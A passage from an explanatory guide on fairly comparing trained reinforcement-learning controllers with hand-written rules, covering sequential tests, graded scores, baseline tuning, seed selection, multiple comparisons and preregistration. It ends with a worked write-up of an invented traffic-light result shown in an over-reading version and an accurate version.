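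With more trials, the gain from matching depends on how often the policies get different results. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, assuming they get different results in 30% of pairs, but acknowledges that papers in the field don't report this rate. If the policies' true success rates were 50% and 70% and their results were independent, they would disagree in half of all pairs. About 96 pairs would then be needed, slightly more than the 93 trials per policy needed without matching.

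### Graded scores

A pass/fail score discards most of the information in a trial. If a run in the invented data succeeds when it scores above 100, the learned policy has 9 successes and the rule has 4, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.06. When the runs are paired, only the learned policy succeeds in five pairs and only the rule succeeds in none, which gives p = 0.0625. The sign-flip test on the original scores gave 0.002. The result also depends on the threshold. If a score of exactly 100 counts as a success, the rule has 6 successes and Fisher's test gives 0.30.

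A graded score gives partial credit, for example for each completed stage of a task. *SHAPE* shows why a graded score between 0 and 1 can't have higher variance than a pass/fail score with the same mean. Since x² ≤ x for any such score x, its variance is at most μ(1−μ), where μ is its mean, and pass/fail scores reach that maximum. Graded scores can also separate two policies that both always fail to finish, if one gets much further.

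*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) measures the savings in trials by reanalysing tests of two robot policies, one trained from scratch and the other pretrained on broader data, then adapted to the task. Its method, N-SCORE, checks the results after every pair of trials and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The table gives the total number of trials over five simulated and five real-robot tasks. The pass/fail row uses STEP, an earlier sequential test that was the most efficient on pass/fail outcomes.

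| Procedure | Simulated trials | Real-robot trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| Stop early, pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| Stop early, graded scores | 598 | 286 |

Graded scores and early stopping together saved 70% of the trials in simulation and 43% on the robots, which the paper rounds to 45%. On a simulated fruit-sorting task, the pass/fail test needed 77 trials per policy and the graded test needed 18. On two real-robot tasks where the pass/fail test was inconclusive after 50 trials, the graded test took 29 and 36. The savings depend partly on the size of the fixed batches, which were 200 trials per policy in simulation and 50 on robots. The paper describes the robot batch size as arbitrary.

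Graded scores also measure partial progress, which success rates leave out. On the hardest tasks in *RoboLab*, the best policy finished only 13.5% of its episodes but earned an average score of 0.44. The score may matter to a laboratory choosing which design to develop further, but a warehouse that needs the box packed cares about the success rate. The experimenter should therefore report the success count beside the score, and fix the stages and their weights before the trials.

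### Tests that stop early

Repeated testing inflates the false positive rate for success counts too, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues found when they simulated Barnard's test, a common alternative to Fisher's. Their method, STEP, avoids the problem. The experimenter sets the permitted false positive rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. A program works out whether to stop for every possible pair of success counts at every stage, spreading the permitted rate of 5% evenly over the planned trials.

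STEP needs few trials to detect a large gap in success rates. One cleaning policy succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP would have found the difference after 8 trials in each condition. For two versions of a towel-folding policy, with success rates of 92% and 56%, it needed 19 trials of each. Two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 76 and 68 of 100 trials, and STEP reached no decision, which is reasonable because reliably detecting a true gap of that size takes roughly 490 trials per policy.

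N-SCORE works like a bet against the claim that the new policy is no better. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen only from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so 20 is the threshold for concluding that the new policy is better. With pass/fail scores, a win is a pair in which only the new policy succeeds. At the maximum stake, five straight wins raise the evidence to 2⁵ = 32, but a single loss reduces it to zero. With smaller stakes, the evidence grows more slowly but a loss doesn't wipe it out.

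N-SCORE's guarantee holds without a fixed maximum number of trials, which makes it slower to reach a decision than STEP on pass/fail outcomes. It requires scores with known upper and lower limits, which excludes rewards that can grow indefinitely. Both methods also assume that every trial draws its starting conditions independently from the same distribution. The towel experiment used five starting positions ten times each, so its result applies mainly to those positions. As with AdaStop, a test that stops early tends to overstate the gap it finds.

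## What else must the write-up disclose, and how should it word the claim?

A confidence interval for the gap between two controllers does not account for how the researchers chose or tuned them. They may have left the rule untuned, or picked the learned policy's settings because those settings happened to score well. Readers can allow for these choices only if the paper discloses them.

### A rule that nobody tuned

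Patterson and colleagues illustrate the problem with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A researcher compares a new learning program, DeepQ, with a downloaded DQN program that still has the settings someone else tuned for a different task. DeepQ does much better. But DQN improves greatly once Patterson and colleagues retune it for Lunar Lander, so much of DeepQ's apparent advantage came from DQN's old settings. More runs with those settings would have measured DQN's poor score more precisely, but would not have made the comparison fair.

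Li and colleagues' results show how much the quality of a baseline can affect the reported gain. Their system rewrites learning algorithms, and they ran it on nine simulated robot tasks from two starting points, their own version of SAC and stronger open-source versions. The median gain over the starting program was 20.1% for their own version and 2.6% for the open-source ones. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the program rewritten from their own SAC scored 9,054 points, 78% more than the original's 5,094, but the unmodified open-source SAC scored 11,002.

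The paper reports gains over both its own baselines and open-source versions, and acknowledges that six of the nine gains over the open-source versions are smaller than the combined spread across seeds. However, the abstract gives median gains of 32% to 84%, all over the paper's own baselines, and states only that improvements persist from stronger starting points.

A hand-written rule has settings too. In the home-heating rule, somebody chose the 0.5 °C margin and the empty-home limits of 18 °C and 27 °C. Trying four values of each of these three numbers gives 64 versions. A fixed traffic timetable's settings are the length of the signal cycle and each direction's share of green time. Engineers have had formulas for calculating these from traffic counts since the 1950s, so a timetable that gives a busy road and a quiet one equal green time is a weak baseline.

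Patterson and colleagues' minimum standard of fairness is to try the same number of settings for every method. A researcher who tried 12 versions of the training program should try at least 12 versions of the rule, on the same scenarios and with the same score. Even that may favor the learned policy, because each training run is itself a long search for better behavior in the simulator. The learned heating policies trained for 500,000 steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that is 500 episodes, enough to test all 64 versions of the heating rule on seven episodes each. Testing a rule takes little compute, so it is easy to tune rules generously, and Patterson and colleagues think it better to risk giving the baseline a small advantage.

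The write-up should state the range and number of settings tried for each method, and the scenarios used. It should also mention if the best value was at an end of the range, because a better one may lie beyond it.

### A random policy and a perfect one

Patterson and colleagues also recommend adding reference policies that make the scores easier to interpret. One is a policy that acts at random. A reviewer once asked one of the researchers to include a random player in a paper on the card game hearts, and the comparison showed that the learned player and its rivals were all strong. Another reference policy is an oracle, which has information that no real controller would have, such as every car's arrival time for traffic lights or a perfect weather forecast for heating.

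In *AHD Agent*, Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short programs for problems such as finding the shortest route through 100 cities. Their results table starts with the optimal routes, which have an average length of 7.73, and the routes from a hand-written rule, which average 9.59. Routes from the trained model's program average 9.04. That is 6% shorter than the rule's routes and closes about 30% of the gap between the rule and the optimum. Without the optimum, a reader couldn't tell whether 6% was nearly all of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

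Suppose a random policy averages 60 points on the invented task and a planner that knows the future averages 120. The rule averages 100, which is 40 points above random and 20 below the planner. The learned policy's extra 4 points close a fifth of that 20-point gap. If the planner averaged only 105, the same 4 points would close four fifths of the gap.

### The best of ten equal settings

Suppose a researcher tries ten settings of a training method, gives each ten runs and reports the setting with the highest mean. Suppose also that all ten settings are in truth equally good. Each observed mean then differs from the shared true average only by luck, with a standard error of σ/√10 = 0.316σ, where σ is the SD of single runs. If the scores are normal, the chance that all ten means lie less than x standard errors above the true average is Φ(x)¹⁰. The expected value of the highest is therefore

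$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx = 1.54 \text{ standard errors}, \qquad 1.54 \times 0.316\,\sigma = 0.49\,\sigma$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the share of it below x. With the learned policy's SD of 5.23 points, luck alone adds about 2.5 points to the reported mean.

| Settings tried | Added by luck, 3 runs each | Added by luck, 10 runs each | In points, 10 runs each |
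|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.67 SD | 0.37 SD | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.89 SD | 0.49 SD | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.08 SD | 0.59 SD | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.45 SD | 0.79 SD | 4.1 |

When the best of a hundred settings is chosen, luck adds as much to its apparent advantage as the whole gap in the invented data. If ten settings and the rule are all equally good, an unpaired t-test will find the best-scoring setting significantly better than the rule about 14% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected for a single setting.

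If all the settings and the rule are tested on the same scenarios, lucky scenarios raise all their scores equally, and the bias from choosing the best setting comes only from luck in training. With a training SD of 1.6 points, the bias from choosing among ten settings falls to 0.8 points. But the paired standard error is smaller too, so a paired test will find a false advantage about one time in five.

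The remedy is to run the chosen setting again with seeds that played no part in the choice, and to report only the new runs. Luck in the first runs can't affect the new mean, so it is an unbiased estimate for that setting. The rule needs the same treatment, because its threshold may also have come out best partly by luck in the scenarios used for tuning.

Patterson and colleagues describe this two-stage approach as a reasonable place to start, but it discards the first-round runs. The chosen setting also may not be the best one, in which case a narrow interval from the second round doesn't show how well the method performs at its best. They also propose an alternative that needs less compute: resample the first-round runs for each setting, record the highest mean, and repeat many times. This shows how much the result of tuning varies, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the average of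 those highest means can't be lower than the best mean originally observed. Fresh seeds are therefore the safer basis for a published score.

In each search, Li and colleagues have a language model write 240 candidate programs. Their system trains nearly all of them briefly, then trains the best five at full length on three seeds and picks the highest scorer. Because picking the highest score biases it upward, they trained the winning PPO and DQN programs again and published the new scores. These were lower on seven of nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale from about 0 to 1, and higher on the other two.

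Selection bias would shift results in that direction, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about 18% of the time. The paper lists the same three seed numbers for its full-length training in general, so some of the original luck may have carried over to the re-tests.

Researchers can also bias the comparison by choosing the task. Patterson and colleagues point out that people who design an algorithm spend months finding environments where it does well and dropping those where it doesn't. Running fresh seeds at a junction chosen for its good results doesn't remove this bias, so the write-up should list every junction tried.

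### Chosen seeds and missing runs

Runs of the same program with different seeds differ only by luck, so a researcher who reports only the best runs overstates how well the method works. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2018 comparison that introduced SAC, in which SAC beat an older algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs per algorithm instead of the original five. When they followed the published description, SAC's average was lower than in the original and its spread was wider. The original code included an option to start with 10,000 random actions, which the paper had not mentioned. Adding those actions restored the average but not the narrow spread.

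Patterson and colleagues then kept only the best five of the 30 runs, which gave the closest match to the published results. They call this practice bad and did it only to test whether seed selection could explain those results. The match doesn't prove that the original researchers chose their seeds, since five unselected runs can give similar results by chance. For normally distributed scores, keeping the best five of 30 raises the mean by about 1.4 SDs. For the invented learned policy, that would be 7.6 points, nearly twice its advantage over the rule.

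The original paper's DDPG baseline was also weak. After Patterson and colleagues tuned DDPG, it did much better than in that paper and was probably better than SAC when neither started with random actions.

The best run can be much better than the average, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained language models on math problems with random rewards, to see how much a model could improve without learning which answers were correct. In one experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% accuracy to 80.0%, but the mean gain was 4.5 percentage points. The other fifteen runs gained less than half a point each on average. They report both figures, and the best run is relevant because they were asking what training can reach. A city that will train one controller should look at the average and at how often training works.

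Leaving out bad runs has a similar effect. If a method collapses in 5% of its runs, excluding them can raise its average from 99.8 to 104. The write-up should therefore give the number of runs started, finished and analyzed, and explain any difference. Nowak (2026) repeated one run in *StructRL*, a study of agents that learn from a map of the moves they have already seen, because the operating system had stopped it for lack of memory. The repeat was acceptable because a memory failure usually has little to do with how good the policy is, and Nowak reused the same seed, which avoids a second random draw. A run that diverges still belongs in the results, perhaps with the worst possible score.

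### Five rules on four measures

Suppose a researcher compares the learned policy with five rules on delay, queue length, fuel use and number of stops, which makes 20 tests. If the policy performs the same as every rule on every measure, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. They are not independent, because delay and queue length tend to rise together and every test involves the same learned policy. This usually lowers the chance, but the expected number of false positives is still one.

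The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, so the correction works whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

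Nowak's main experiment shows the difference. After ten training runs on each of three maze-like tasks, the new method solved them in 9, 8 and 5 runs, while plain DQN managed 1, 1 and 0. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.033. Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.0167, so the third difference is not significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all three pass. (The paper itself reports bootstrap intervals for a different measure, without any correction for multiple comparisons.)

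With ten runs per method, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raises the smallest significant gap in an unpaired t-test from 0.94 to about 1.57 SDs. A sign-flip test on ten pairs can still pass, but only if all ten differences point the same way, which gives a p-value of 0.00195. If one pair goes the other way, or if there are only nine pairs, the p-value is at least 0.0039 and the test fails.

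A claim that the learned policy beats all five rules needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the researcher makes it only if all five tests are significant. If the policy is actually no better than one of the rules, the test against that rule will wrongly favor the policy at most 2.5% of the time. Correction is needed when any one of the 20 results would have been enough for a headline claim.

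### Writing the plan before the runs

Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons. The simplest way is to name one main comparison in advance, such as average delay against the strongest tuned rule, and test it at the full 5% level. The researcher can still report the other 19 comparisons, with raw differences and intervals, as suggestions for later studies. This also prevents what they call HARKing ("hypothesis after results known"), in which a researcher reruns experiments and switches measures until the new algorithm wins.

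Readers can't see from a finished paper when its authors chose the main comparison. Nowak addressed this by writing a text file before each block of experiments. It listed the task, seeds, methods, training budget, measures and the rule for interpreting the result. Nowak then stored the file's SHA-256 checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

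One plan concerned agents whose observations contained 1,000 irrelevant numbers. The plan was to count a redesigned network as a success if at least seven of its ten runs learned the task reliably, at most two of the ordinary network's ten did, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. All ten of the redesigned network's runs learned the task reliably, and none of the ordinary network's did.

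Another plan covered a final step in which a new network learns to copy the decisions derived from the map. It required the share of starting positions solved to rise by at least 0.10 in at least nine of ten seeds. The average gain was about 0.075, from 0.84 to 0.91. That is less than Nowak had set out to find, but a reader who hadn't seen the plan might take it for a clear success.

The appendix also lists changes to the plans. Nowak revised one rule twice after it failed, and counts only the final version's results on new seeds as a test.

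Nowak kept both the files and their checksums. A checksum shows that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded, but an author who holds both could replace them. Posting the plan or its checksum before the first run, on a public site that dates it, is stronger evidence and takes a few minutes.

### What conference checklists ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) describes how its wording on error bars has changed since. In 2021 authors had to say whether they had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2023 they could report other information about statistical significance instead, and in 2024 they had to say whether they had defined their error bars suitably and correctly.

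Recht, a computer scientist, thinks the 2021 question was reasonable because it is worth checking whether a method's results are stable or vary wildly, as they do in reinforcement learning on simulated robots. He regards the later additions as "statistics creep". But requiring a definition is useful when comparing ten runs, because "104 ± 1.7" could mean several different things.

The checklist is a disclosure rule and doesn't require more runs. The guidelines from NeurIPS (2022) allow authors to answer "no" if they justify it, and one sample justification is that error bars would take too much computing. The author template from NeurIPS (2026) allows up to nine pages of content, but the checklist and technical appendices don't count towards the limit, so a lack of space doesn't justify omitting seeds or tuning ranges. The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) also include "Negative Results"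 as a type of contribution, which could help a researcher who finds that a well-tuned timetable does as well as a learned policy.

The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is more specific about tuning. Authors confirm that they have reported the range of settings considered, how they chose the best one, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and a measure of variation. These items would expose most of the problems above if authors applied them to the baseline as carefully as to their own method. Its items on experimental results don't cover the number of comparisons made or whether the authors named the main one in advance.

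### The invented result, written up twice

A write-up of the invented data needs facts that the twenty scores don't contain. Suppose the task is to control the traffic lights at one simulated junction, each score is an average over 20 test episodes, and the rule switches the lights when a queue passes a threshold. Before the ten runs, the researchers tried 12 training set-ups and 12 versions of the rule. As above, a random policy averages 60 and a planner given every arrival in advance averages 120.

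This version over-reads the result:

> Our reinforcement learning controller significantly outperforms the rule-based baseline (104 ± 1.7 vs. 100 ± 1.4, p < 0.0001), a large effect (d = 2.45). It won every run, so the probability that the improvement is due to chance is below 0.01%. Reinforcement learning is therefore superior to hand-written rules for traffic control.

This one is accurate:

> At one simulated junction, policies trained with our method scored 4.0 points more on average than a tuned threshold rule (104.0 against 100.0; 95% paired t interval for the difference, 2.8 to 5.2; ten runs). A random policy scored 60, and a planner that knew every arrival in advance scored 120. The difference is 0.82 times the pooled SD of single runs (4.86 points). In each run we trained a new policy (training seeds 11 to 20) and tested it and the rule on the same 20 episodes (scenario seeds 111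 to 120). We had chosen the training set-up and the rule's threshold from 12 versions of each, using other seeds. We chose this as the main comparison before the ten runs, and we report all ten. None of the ten policies failed, but a failure rate as high as 28% is compatible with this result. We have not tested other junctions, other traffic patterns or real traffic.

The second version starts with the raw difference and includes the random policy and the planner for scale, since 4 points could otherwise be a large difference or almost none.

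Both values of d are correct for the same 4-point gap, but 2.45 is the paired version. Readers will probably assume the usual pooled SD and think the gap is three times as large, relative to the spread of runs, as it really is. The second wording therefore states which SD it divides by and how large that SD is. It also drops the word "large", because Cohen's labels don't show whether 4 points matter at a junction.

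The first version doesn't label its ± values as standard errors, and it omits the number of runs. These standard errors describe each mean separately, so they don't show how uncertain the paired difference is. The interval from 2.8 to 5.2 shows that uncertainty, and a statistician can see from its label which formula to check.

The sentence about chance misinterprets the p-value. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two controllers are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that, under sensible assumptions, as many as 26% of results with p = 0.05 may be false alarms. The rate is much lower for a p-value of 0.00003, but that p-value still covers only random variation and would be just as small if nobody had tuned the rule. "It won every run" is true and could stay, as a count of ten out of ten.

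The sentence about training and scenario seeds shows that the ten scores come from ten separately trained policies. A reader of the first version couldn't rule out that the researchers had trained one policy and tested it ten times. The seed numbers also let another laboratory with the code repeat the runs exactly.

The sentence on tuning lets the reader check that the rule got as many attempts as the learned policy and that the reported scores come from seeds that weren't used to choose the set-ups. If the researchers had reported the best of 12 set-ups on the seeds they used to choose it, part of the 4 points would be luck. Naming the main comparison in advance also stops the researchers from testing several measures and presenting the one that came out best.

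"Reinforcement learning is superior to hand-written rules" goes far beyond a test of one training method against one rule at one junction. The second version limits the claim to what the researchers tested and lists what they didn't test. It includes the failure rate because the average could hide a training run that produces a controller that jams the junction, which is the outcome a city would fear most.

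The second version is about three times as long. Authors short of space can move the seeds and tuning details to the methods section, but the abstract should keep the raw difference, its interval and the words "at one simulated junction".
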